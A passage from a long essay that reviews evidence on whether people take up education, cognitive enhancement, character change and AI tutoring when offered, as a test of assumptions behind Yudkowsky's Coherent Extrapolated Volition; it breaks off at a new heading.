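American estimates have a similar problem, because researchers usually compare states that changed their compulsory schooling laws at different times and assume that the states were otherwise developing alike. In *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling*, Stephens and Yang (2014) point out that schools were improving faster in some places than in others, which could make the laws look more effective than they were. When they allowed trends to differ by region, the benefits to wages, employment and marriage were no longer statistically significant, and many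 estimates had the opposite sign from the one expected.

The extra years may still have been useful. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens, in *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling*, assembled a new record of early state laws and matched it to the 1940 census. They found that a year of school raised earnings by 6.4 to 7.9 per cent for white men born in the United States between 1885 and 1912, with the largest gains among the lowest earners. On these figures, many early leavers did lose money, but much less than the higher estimates imply.

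All these people also left school in a different economy. *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?* notes that the evidence of gains comes from laws passed many decades ago. A teenager who leaves at 16 today has fewer factory jobs to go to, so the loss from leaving may be larger now, but we can't tell from the old reforms.

*Staying in School*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a study in which 74 per cent of dropouts said they would have stayed if they could decide again. This is easy to say as an adult who no longer has to sit through the lessons, but these adults also know how leaving turned out, which they could only guess at when they were 16. Their regret is some evidence that they misjudged the choice when they were younger, and it fits one of Yudkowsky's tests for a mistaken decision, which is whether the person would look back on it with regret.

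### Courses open to anyone

Unlike school and university, free courses for adults usually have neither a timetable nor anyone who notices when a student stops coming. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) have no entry requirements and usually no fee. They come closer than a university place does to the world Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, because people can have as much teaching as they ask for.

Registering for a MOOC takes a few seconds, so people may do it out of curiosity. Leaving one early is therefore weaker evidence of what someone wants than leaving a university, which they had to apply to and perhaps move house for.

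Joining a community college takes more commitment, but these colleges also admit a broad range of students, and in Michigan they can be free. Burland and colleagues note that the state's largest aid programme for low-income students paid full tuition only at community colleges. Dynarski and colleagues report that 15 per cent of new full-time students at Washtenaw Community College, near Ann Arbor, completed a two-year degree within three years. Some of the rest may have moved to a four-year college first. Many community college students also take longer because they study part-time, perhaps to fit classes around jobs or children. At Grand Rapids Community College 68 per cent of students are part-time, compared with 3 per cent at Ann Arbor.

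The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asks adults whether they took part in education or training in the past year and whether they had wanted to do more. Most of those who took no part say they did not want to. This is a stated preference, and people may say they don't want a course because they can't picture one that would suit them. But it should carry as much weight as a stated wish to learn.

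### People who study by choice

The history of American schooling supports the optimistic view that people take up education when it is offered. At the start of the twentieth century, few Americans finished high school, and within two generations about half did. Compulsory schooling explains only part of this increase. The early laws that Clay and her co-authors studied mainly made children complete the sixth, seventh and eighth years of school, which come before high school. Many families chose to keep their children in school after that, when the law would have let them work.

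They had reasons besides a love of learning. Towns built free high schools close to where people lived, and offices began to pay well for people who could write letters and keep accounts. Parents also often made the choice. So the long rise shows that people will take up education in huge numbers when it is nearby, free and rewarded, and most of their neighbours are doing the same. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if education no longer affected their income, as in Yudkowsky's imagined future.

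People who study without a job in mind are better evidence on that point. Hundreds of thousands of retired people in Britain belong to the University of the Third Age, a network of local groups whose members teach one another subjects such as history and Spanish, without exams or certificates. Adults also pay for evening classes in pottery and learn instruments they will never play in public. They are a minority of adults, but they show that some people keep learning when nobody rewards or requires it.

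Young people who do well at school usually go to college. Among the HAIL students, whom the researchers had picked for their high marks, 90 per cent went to college even without the promise, and 63 per cent had a bachelor's degree within six years. But across the United States, only 18 per cent of students who start at a community college have a two-year degree six years later, and 13 per cent have a bachelor's degree. Both groups enrolled by choice, but a much smaller share of the community college students finished.

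Money and background clearly affect who finishes college. Dynarski and colleagues report that among Americans born in the 1980s, 54 per cent of those from the richest quarter of families earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 9 per cent from the poorest quarter. Differences in how much they wanted to learn are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

The experiments support obstacles other than the fee more than the other four explanations for turning down an offer. Help with a form led students to complete more college, and a guarantee against an unexpected bill more than doubled applications to a university that was already cheap. In both cases, researchers made a specific change for randomly chosen people and saw a large response.

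Ignorance of the offer matters less. Telling students about free tuition led to some extra applications but no detectable increase in enrolment. The effect of doubt is harder to judge, because the Michigan students doubted that they could afford the university, and no experiment here changed what people believed about how much they would learn. The lower estimates from the school-leaving laws suggest that some doubts about the benefit are justified.

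Procrastination could explain many of these findings, but there is little direct evidence for it. The HAIL offer and the help at H&R Block both gave people less reason to delay, but they also reduced risk or effort. Neither experiment varied the start date or required people to answer yes or no, which would have helped to separate the effect of procrastination from those of risk and effort.

Other people do not want the improvement. Even with the HAIL offer, about a third of the students did not apply. Some of them may still have faced obstacles, but many adults told OECD interviewers that they did not want to train, and there is no good reason to disbelieve them all.

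Cheap or free education gets many people to start, but far fewer finish. The HAIL offer and the help at H&R Block each made a single decision easier. College then gave students a timetable, classmates and exams, so they did not have to decide every evening whether to study. Someone taking a MOOC does have to keep making that decision, so an easier start may help her less. Even with a timetable, most students who start at a community college have no degree six years later.

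## Do people want to be smarter or better than they are?

A degree takes years of work, so someone who gives up on one may still want to be better educated. If the work is what puts people off, they should be keener on a pill or brain implant that would take much less effort. Whether people want a better character needs separate evidence, because CEV depends on people wishing to be better as well as smarter.

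### Who takes drugs to think better

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or device that a healthy person uses to think, remember or concentrate better. The best-known examples are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines such as Adderall, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. A dose wears off within a day or so, so it brings a lasting gain only if the person uses the time to learn something. But taking one suggests that the person wants a sharper mind enough to accept some risk.

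The most widely quoted figures come from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire that Maier, Ferris and Winstock analysed in 2018. According to Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise*, 14 per cent of respondents in 2017 had taken a stimulant to boost their mental performance in the past year, up from 5 per cent in 2015. The 2017 figure was nearly 30 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in the United Kingdom.

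People interested in drugs are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. Maier acknowledged this, but said that studies of the general population found similar rates. The survey also counted illegal stimulants such as cocaine. The apparent rise in the survey's rates is harder to trust than the rates themselves, because different volunteers answered each time, 79,640 in 2015 and only 29,758 in 2017.

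Other surveys give lower figures. The British figure below comes from *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*, which pooled the answers of 4,997 students. The German figures come from a representative sample of about 22,000 adults.

| Who answered | What they took to think better | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global Drug Survey volunteers in 15 countries, 2017 | Stimulants, legal or illegal, in the past year | 14% |
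| University students in the United Kingdom | Modafinil, methylphenidate or dexamphetamine, ever | 6.9% |
| German adults, 2019–20 | Any prescription drug, in the past year | 3.7% |
| German adults, 2019–20 | Drinks containing caffeine, in the past year | 62.4% |

Estimates vary widely with the sample and the wording of the question, so *Performance-related substance use in everyday life and work*, a 2026 German review, treats recurring patterns as more reliable than single percentages. One clear pattern is that few people take prescription drugs to think better, while most take caffeine. The German survey excluded coffee that people drank purely for other reasons. So most adults will use an enhancer when it is cheap, legal, familiar and mild.

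The German answers also make it less clear what people want. Those who took prescription drugs to improve their performance most often took antidepressants, followed by beta blockers, which slow the heart and steady the hands. ADHD drugs came third. When the survey asked all respondents what they might take a drug for, they most often chose calming their nerves and concentrating better.

### More effort, worse thinking

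In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs using a puzzle that resembles everyday planning. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each one they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

The participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg tent worth 9 points, a 5 kg stove worth 7 and a 5 kg box of books worth 6. The tent has the most value per kilogram, but adding either of the other items would exceed the limit, so packing it scores only 9. The stove and books together score 13. A dozen items have thousands of possible combinations, so people do better with a method than by trial and error.

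Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not detectably change that. But methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine made people work longer and move more items in and out of the knapsack. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Modafinil had a smaller effect on effort, which could have been due to chance.

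The extra effort was less productive. On all three drugs, each move added less value to the knapsack, and the finished knapsacks were worth slightly less on average. Bowman and her co-authors attributed this to a more random search, because the first full knapsack people put together had fewer of the right items. People who had been unusually productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been unproductive tended to rise above it.

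This was a small experiment with single doses, and one puzzle can't represent all thinking. Surgeons, for example, may benefit from modafinil in some situations, although Scientific American reports that larger studies find smaller and conflicting gains. The puzzle rewards careful search, whereas many people take stimulants to get through dull work. A drug that made Ana more persistent could help her finish twenty routine statistics exercises even if it made her worse at a difficult proof.

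### Would more people take a better drug?

Few people take today's enhancers, perhaps because the drugs offer little benefit. Someone who refuses a pill that spoils her sleep and barely helps her think could still want one that was safe and worked.

Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use*, described hypothetical enhancement drugs to 2,877 German students. They varied each drug's price, the size and likelihood of its benefit, and the likelihood of side effects. Students were more willing to take a drug if its benefit was large and likely, and less willing if it was expensive or likely to have side effects.

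Even a safe enhancer might not attract most people. About 65 per cent of the students in Sattler's study firmly refused to take enhancers. *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* reports that 77 per cent of students who did not use such drugs said they would refuse even a safe one if it gave them an advantage over others. The researchers concluded that these students cared more about fairness than about side effects. The paper also mentions a German study in which most students would consider a safe drug, so the answer seems to depend on the question.

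Objections about fairness make sense in a university where students compete for marks, but they would be much weaker in Yudkowsky's imagined future, where anyone could ask for the same upgrade. The wish to keep up with competitors would weaken too. That wish may be one reason the students in Sattler's study were more willing to take a drug when many of their peers did.

Students were more willing to take the drugs if they put off their work, suffered from test anxiety or had little interest in studying for its own sake. They may have seen a pill as a way to cope with a course they wanted to be over. An AI that fulfils requests would give them the pill, but the fact that they want it is weak evidence that they want to grow.

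Estimates of future demand also depend on what researchers count as a yes. In the German adult survey, 40 per cent of people gave at least a "half and half" answer when asked if they could imagine taking a prescription drug for one or more kinds of mental improvement. The figure falls to 25 per cent if only "probably" and "absolutely" count, and to 8 per cent if only "absolutely" does. All three figures are higher than the 3.7 per cent who had done so in the past year.

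### Chips in the brain

An implant could in principle do far more than a stimulant, and its effects would not wear off. In Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* (2022), 20 per cent of American adults said they would want a brain chip that let them process information better, and 78 per cent said they would not. Men were more likely than women to want one, and less religious people were more likely to than religious people, but no more than a third of any of these groups did. Young adults were about as likely to want one as the oldest adults, once the analysts adjusted for religion, education and gender.

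This is weaker evidence against a general wish to be smarter than it looks, because many respondents doubted that the chips would make people wiser. Only 24 per cent thought widespread use would improve people's decisions, while 42 per cent expected no difference and 31 per cent expected worse decisions. A person who rejects an implant that she thinks won't improve her judgement may still want better judgement.

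Fear of losing control seems to matter as well. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported that 59 per cent of the 10,260 people in the Pew survey found the technology more acceptable if they could turn its effects off. The headline overstates this, since someone can find an implant more acceptable and still not want one. But an off switch would matter less to people whose only objection was to being cleverer.

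Pew Research Center's *Majorities favor using brain chips to help people who are paralyzed* (2022), another summary of the survey, reports that most Americans favoured using brain implants to help people who are paralysed or to treat mental decline in old age. An implant might restore an 80-year-old woman's memory to what it was at 50, or raise a 50-year-old woman's memory by the same amount above her best. Many people would apparently accept the first and refuse the second, though the gain is equal. They seem to use their normal, healthy selves as the standard, and to see less reason to go above it.

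In an earlier Pew survey, from 2016, 32 per cent of Americans wanted an implant that would greatly improve their mental abilities and 66 per cent did not, McKnight's Senior Living reported. The two surveys described the chip differently, so the lower figure in the later survey may not mean that support has fallen.

More recent research suggests that people would rather work at improving their minds than have them altered by a drug or procedure. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) report two laboratory studies in Austria and Switzerland with about 200 people each. They compared "active" methods, such as memory exercises, brain-training games and learning to control brain activity, with "passive" ones, such as drugs, electrical stimulation, implants and gene editing. People were considerably more willing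 to use the active methods, even though these take weeks or months of practice.

An earlier online study by Grinschgl and others found the same gap, about 1.3 standard deviations wide. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, the average rating for active methods is higher than about 90 per cent of the ratings for passive ones.

This is awkward for the argument that people would choose improvement if only it took no effort, because here they preferred the kind that takes effort. The comparison isn't clean, because the passive methods also seem riskier, and telling a researcher you would practise for months is easier than doing it. But the brain-training apps Elevate and Lumosity each have more than 50 million users, even though Grinschgl and colleagues say that most enhancement methods, active or passive, currently do little or nothing for healthy adults. Like registrations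 for free online courses, these numbers show interest but not how many people kept practising.

### Traits people would rather not enhance

People's willingness to enhance themselves also depends on which trait would change. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008, *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*) examined whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as being at ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

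Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks the traits by how important people rated them to identity. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness came at the bottom. Concentration was in the lower half, with self-control and creativity above it. Motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness were at the top. Participants' most common worry about changing the traits near the top was that they would no longer be authentic.

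This order is a problem for volition-based alignment. Someone who asks an AI for a better memory and stronger concentration, but wants her motivation and kindness left alone, will become more capable without wanting anything different. Better self-control might help Ana more than a better memory, because she could stick to her plan to study. But few people wanted to enhance their self-control either, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in *Improved Cores Unwanted* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson suspected that people protect their most cherished beliefs in the same way. If he is right, some people would resist even the "knew more" part of CEV when it affected beliefs they identify with.

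This reluctance was easy to shift. Riis and colleagues showed participants advertising slogans that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling a person. The enabling version made participants more interested in changing a fundamental trait and removed their preference for changing less fundamental ones. To take an invented example, a pill for shy people could be advertised with "Become a more outgoing person", which suggests it would turn you into someone else, or with "Let people meet the real you", which suggests you were already outgoing but something was in the way.

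It is unclear which answer reflects what people want. The enabling slogan may have eased a confused fear that they would no longer be themselves if they became more sociable, or it may have persuaded them to accept a change they had good reason to avoid. Either way, an AI that offers people improvements will have to describe those improvements, and its wording may determine how many people accept. If so, a designer could not treat the number who accept as independent evidence that people wanted to improve.

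How morally acceptable participants found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Many people might therefore be happy to live in a world that offers upgrades to everyone but decline their own. Yudkowsky's "pedestrians" could be more common than he expected without being hostile to people who upgrade.

The method matters for character as it does for intelligence. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* describes a survey in which people considered a compulsory programme to increase children's empathy. Support was about 43 points higher when the children would play a video game than when they would take a pill. These people were judging what schools should do to other people's children, so we can infer little from the figure about what they want for themselves. But both versions had the same aim, and people objected mainly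 to the pill. Refusing a drug for kindness is therefore weak evidence that someone does not want to be kinder.

### Changing one's character by practice

Many people say they would like to be different when researchers ask them without mentioning a pill. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) cites research across many countries in which an average of 60 per cent of young adults wanted to change their personality. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) mentions a 2016 study in which the figure was 78 per cent. That study counted anyone who wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience). It is easier to want more of one trait than to say that you are trying to change your personality.

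Older people have fewer such goals than the young, but the goals are still common in middle and old age. Gander and Wagner surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 desirable traits, such as kindness, creativity and perseverance. On average, participants wanted more of every trait. The German speakers, unlike the English speakers, had signed up for an online programme to increase their well-being, so they were probably keener on change than most people.

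Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional Personality Trait Change*, followed university students over a term and found that those who wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it by the end, and that their daily behaviour shifted in the same direction. Gander and Wagner describe the link between wanting to change and later change as robust. Much of the evidence is self-reported, though, and a student who hopes to become more outgoing may describe himself that way before his friends notice any difference.

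In a later experiment, *You Have to Follow Through* (2019), Hudson and his colleagues let students choose small weekly tasks that matched the trait they wanted. A shy student might agree to greet a shop assistant. Students who completed more tasks changed more, while accepting tasks without doing them brought no such benefit. This fits the idea that people change by repeatedly acting differently. But the researchers did not randomly assign who completed the tasks, so students who were already changing, or who had an easier term, may have found the tasks easier to finish.

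A randomised trial gives better evidence that help can lead people to change. Stieger and colleagues (2021) offered volunteers a smartphone app that coached them for a few months towards a personality change they chose, and made some of them wait before starting. Those who used the app reported more of the change they wanted than those who were still waiting. Friends and relatives also noticed a change in people who had wanted to increase a trait, but not clearly in those who had wanted to reduce one.

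Many of the volunteers dropped out before the end, so the later results are a better guide to people who persist than to everyone who starts. The volunteers had also sought a way to change, which most people who say they would like to be more organised never do. Personality change therefore resembles adult education in that many people want it and can act on that wish, but the gains depend on small tasks that are easy to skip.

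Riis and colleagues found that mood and self-confidence were among the traits people least wanted to change with a drug. Yet when researchers ask people what they would change about themselves, the top answers are feeling less anxious and less depressed. People's reluctance to use a drug is also hard to reconcile with their wish to change their personality through practice, unless the method explains much of the difference.

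### Less anxious before more honest

Yudkowsky's clause about "the people we wished we were" relies on moral wishes, such as Fred's wish to be free of hatred, and not just on wishes to feel better. To find out how common moral wishes are, Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to do the same for the participants.

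Participants had less desire to change morally important traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. Reynolds reports how often various changes were among the top three that people in one group wanted:

| Desired change | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Less anxious | 48% |
| Less depressed | 44% |
| More compassionate | 9% |
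| More moral in general | 3% |

A top-three list measures priorities, so these figures do not mean that 97 per cent of people have no wish to be more moral. Someone who can't sleep for worry may sensibly deal with that before working on their generosity. People can also name moral improvements when asked. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 participants each described one change that would make them more moral. They most often wanted to be more compassionate, and they mentioned doing good things more often than giving up bad ones.

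Gander and Wagner found that a trait's connection with well-being predicted how much people wanted to change it, but its moral value did not. This suggests that people are not avoiding morality in particular. The result differs from Sun and Goodwin's, perhaps because all 24 of Gander and Wagner's traits were virtues or strengths, and none was a source of misery like anxiety. Both results fit the idea that people mainly want changes that would make their own lives go better.

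### What CEV would find

If these answers are a fair guide, an AI that worked out who people wish they were would find that many want to be calmer, happier, more sociable and more productive, but only a little more honest or fair. People changed in these ways would carry out their plans better without necessarily having much kinder aims. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good evidence for a widespread wish to be morally better, and these surveys suggest only a weak one.

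That is less damaging to CEV than it appears. Reynolds notes that participants also wanted to be less angry, which could be enough to stop Fred. Even if he wanted to lose his rage only because it makes him miserable, Steve would be just as safe. A weak wish can also matter if almost nobody has the opposite one. Gander and Wagner found that people wanted more of every strength on average, so an AI looking for wishes that cohere might find more agreement on kindness than on ambition, even though the wish for kindness is weaker.

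People also have wishes about one another. According to a London Business School article about Sun's co-author Berman, people want others to be good but are less interested in becoming better themselves. Since CEV extrapolates the wishes of humanity as a whole, it could count both Ana's wish that her neighbours were more honest and their wish that she were. Everyone might then agree to a general improvement that few would seek alone. This would be a stronger basis for moral growth than private ambition, but people would still have to accept for themselves the changes they want in others.

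Defenders of CEV could also say that people do not wish to be more moral because they underrate their own faults. Reynolds cites earlier research showing that people often believe they are more honest and trustworthy than others. Leach and Iyer (2023), in a review of research on moral improvement, argue that the wish to see oneself as good and consistent can outweigh the wish to become better. Wanting to improve means admitting a fault. CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more, including more about how they treat others. A man who ranked compassion low among the traits he wanted to improve might want to change if he learned how often his jokes had hurt his wife.

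Part of Sun and Goodwin's evidence counts against this reply. The desire for moral change was still weaker after they adjusted for how participants rated their current traits. Participants who rated themselves lower on a trait generally wanted to improve it more, but this link was weaker for moral traits, so people who admitted to a moral fault were not much more eager to fix it. The participants' friends and relatives also gave moral change a low priority, and they had less reason to flatter the participants than the participants themselves did. However, the participants had chosen these people, who presumably liked them as they were. A colleague who had suffered from a participant's dishonesty might have answered differently.

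Nobody has tested the reply directly by showing people accurate evidence of how their conduct affects others and then asking again what they want to change. If many more of them then put honesty or compassion near the top, ignorance would explain much of why they hadn't before, and CEV's "knew more" clause could supply much of the missing desire to be morally better. If they accepted the evidence and still asked first to be less anxious, CEV would have to treat that as their wish.

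## Given an AI that can teach or simply answer, which do people choose?

A student using an AI system can ask for a lesson or for the finished answer, and either is available immediately at the same price. The lesson involves no forms, travel or side effects, so most of the obstacles that keep people away from courses and brain implants are gone, but it still takes more time and effort than the answer. The 2001 argument for a request-fulfilling AI depends on the assumption that people mostly choose to improve when they can. If that is true, we would expect many students to ask for the lesson despite the extra time and effort.

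Answer-getting means using an AI to get a finished result without doing the work that would build the skill. Tutoring use means asking for explanations, hints or practice while doing the work oneself. Ana's request for her finished homework is answer-getting. Researchers can't always tell the two apart from a transcript, because a student who asks for a full solution may copy it or work through it line by line.

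### What students say they want

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three public secondary schools in China about what an AI tutor should do when a pupil is stuck on a maths problem. About 66 per cent chose hints that would let them keep thinking, 18 per cent wanted more time, and 14 per cent wanted the tutor to ask what they had not understood. Only ten pupils, or 3 per cent, wanted to be given the correct answer.

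The pupils also described in their own words what an AI tutor should never do, and about 55 per cent wrote that it should never give the answer directly. This is stronger evidence than a ticked box because the pupils had to think of the reply themselves, although the questions about hints may have suggested the idea to some of them.

Teachers passed on the invitations, so some pupils may have given the answers a teacher would like, even though the survey was anonymous. They were also imagining the difficulty, with no homework due the next morning. Few pupils wanted to struggle indefinitely. If an AI could detect that they were stuck, 52 per cent wanted small hints first and stronger help if those failed.

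### What students ask for

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examines what students typed to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 500 conversations, containing 12,650 messages, from university courses in science, medicine and computing. Four hundred of the conversations came from optional study tools built to guide students, quiz them or help them reflect. The other hundred came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted AI assistant for all their coursework.

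The AI model GPT-5 scored each student message between 0 and 1. Questions about how a process works, or what would happen if something changed, counted as exploratory, while requests for an answer or a template counted as answer-seeking. The researchers then classified whole conversations.

| Type of conversation | Guided study tools | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-seeking | 66.5% | 92% |
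| Mixed | 18% | 6% |
| Exploratory | 15.5% | 2% |

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. When two people sorted the same conversations by hand, they chose the same category only 59 per cent of the time.

"Answer-seeking" also covers more than getting answers from the AI. One guided tool, which quizzed medical students on past exam questions, scored lowest for exploration even though the students were testing themselves as its makers intended. Human raters checked 245 conversations for signs that students were relying on the AI to do an assignment, and found none in 81 per cent of them. The paper's abstract describes students pasting in assignment questions word for word, but the researchers later conclude that students rarely did this and usually put homework questions in their own words. So students were seeking a result in most conversations, but nobody knows how many of them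 skipped the work.

Some students resisted being taught. One biochemistry class used two of the tools. One tool gave the answer if a student pressed for it, while the other kept asking questions until the student showed some understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, resistance to guidance was 0.16 with the lenient tool and 0.33 with the strict one. But the class used the strict tool later in the semester, when students had less time and may have tired of AI tutors.

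The 3 per cent of Chinese pupils who wanted direct answers and the 92 per cent of conversations that sought them are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues counted schoolchildren, while Kobler and colleagues counted university students' conversations. Suppose nine students each have one conversation, in which they ask for an explanation, and a tenth has 27, in which he asks only for answers. Then 75 per cent of the conversations seek answers, although 90 per cent of the students never ask for them. A fair comparison would need data on what the same people want and what they do.

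### Falling short of their own ideal

*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with 53 physics students at Virginia Tech, almost all in their first year. The students reported how often they used AI for each of six purposes and how often they thought people should use it for that purpose "to best foster learning".

| Purpose | Use AI more than they think best | About as much | Less |
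|---|---|---|---|
| Getting solutions | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Getting hints | 31% | 43% | 25% |
| Checking their work | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| Getting concepts explained | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| Summarising course material | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Generating practice problems | 8% | 33% | 59% |

Half the students in the physics course said they used AI to get solutions at least once a week. The true figure may be higher, because the course did not allow AI on graded homework, which gave students a reason to underreport their use.

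As a sceptic about premise 4 would predict, students took more finished solutions, and asked for less practice, than they thought good for their learning. Ignorance can't be the main reason, since about half already believed they were overdoing it. For those students, CEV's "knew more" clause would have little left to correct. When O'Brien and colleagues asked students what would lead them to use AI, 71 per cent agreed that it would be more convenient than visiting an instructor, and 65 per cent that deadlines would push them to it.

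The researchers then taught the class for two sessions about how LLMs work and how they affect learning. Afterwards, 75 per cent reported getting solutions more often than they thought best. Students had apparently lowered their view of how often was best, since they had hardly had time to change their habits. But only 42 students answered the second survey. It was anonymous, so the researchers could not match each student's replies across the two surveys, and part of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

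The question was about learning, however, and students want other things too. A student who copies a solution at midnight may know that it teaches her nothing, prefer to sleep, and have no regrets the next day. The survey shows that many students see this trade-off, but not how many regret their choice.

### A tutor that waits for questions

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, built an AI tutor called Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving them the answers. Khanmigo launched in March 2023, and by October 2025 Khan Academy expected it to reach a million American schoolchildren that school year, according to School Administrator's *A Conversation with Sal Khan* (2025). Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said in a 2023 TED talk that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", as quoted in NEPC's *And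 I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, a critical commentary.

Three years later, in an April 2026 interview with the education news site Chalkbeat, Khan said that for many students the tutor had been "a non-event" because they "just didn't use it much". In the same interview, carried in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compared the tutor to a human teacher who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come for help. "Some will; most won't," he said. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 per cent of students with access engage with Khanmigo, though that still amounts to an average of 269,000 interactions each weekday.

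The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily maths sessions for pupils who had fallen behind, while pupils in the other grades had their usual extra lessons. The sessions were compulsory and the software was free, so nobody had to sign up, find a computer or set aside an evening.

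The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Ninety-six per cent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of her practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. The 96 per cent is compatible with Khan Academy's platform-wide figure of 15 per cent, since a pupil who tries the tutor once in a supervised room may not count as engaging with it.

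| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", giving up, or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Pupils naturally give short replies to a tutor that keeps asking questions, so more of these exchanges may have been useful than the 14.5 per cent suggests. Requests for the answer were also a small part of the total. Khanmigo would not have given the answer, so pupils who did not want a lesson mostly carried on without the tutor.

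Pupils who carried on alone were not necessarily refusing to learn. They practised for about half an hour a week, and a pupil who multiplies wrongly may spot the mistake without help. But they were in the sessions because they were behind in maths, so it is hard to believe they could correct most of their mistakes alone. In *Have You Considered AI in Your Classroom*, teachers in a separate pilot told Michigan Virtual that Khanmigo worked better for older or more self-motivated students.

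In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it, so forgetting to click was evidently not what kept most pupils away. Pupils still had to type a question and think about the reply, just as people automatically enrolled on a course still have to do the work.

Making the tutor stricter did not make answer-seekers eager to learn either. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a live test in which a change to Khanmigo made it give away the final answer about 86 per cent less often. The measure of pupils' thinking in their conversations fell by 18 per cent, and the researchers had the impression that more pupils were passively fishing for the answer. Other measures of activity rose, perhaps because the tutor also replied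 faster.

Khan objected when people took his remarks to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He later explained in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had been talking about the first version. The redesigned tutor, which Khan Academy planned to give all its partner school districts in the summer of 2026, offers help during an exercise and prompts pupils to explain how they got an answer. The trial ended too early to test the new version. In a smaller experiment reported by Chalkbeat, Oreopoulos and his colleagues used a chatbot that appeared without pupils asking for it, and pupils had to answer correctly before they could move on. Those who had the chatbot worked more slowly and made fewer mistakes.

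Those designs may well get more pupils to use a tutor, but they do so by no longer waiting for pupils to ask. An AI that fulfils requests waits to be asked, as the first Khanmigo did, but unlike that version it would also give the answer to any pupil who wanted it.

### Children who never logged on

Two more randomised trials tested whether a person in the room makes a difference. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied American primary schoolchildren with access to an AI reading platform. Schools were supposed to give them at least two half-hour sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some children to small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school programme staff in District A and older pupils in District B.

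| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children without a helper who ever used the platform | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Minutes a week without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The helpers raised the number of stories children read by 71 per cent in one district and 80 per cent in the other, even though check-ins and discussion took up about half of each session. But they did not detectably raise the share of children who ever used the platform, and use stayed far below the 30 minutes a week the provider recommends. Children who used it without a helper were more likely to be doing well at school already.

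Children logged on in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks. In the weeks they did log on, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. A seven-year-old does not decide alone how to spend a school session, and many of the missed weeks could be due to adults cancelling sessions or choosing another activity. The trials are therefore good evidence that access does not guarantee use, but they do little to show that nearly half of the children turned down a chance to learn.

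### When students like being taught

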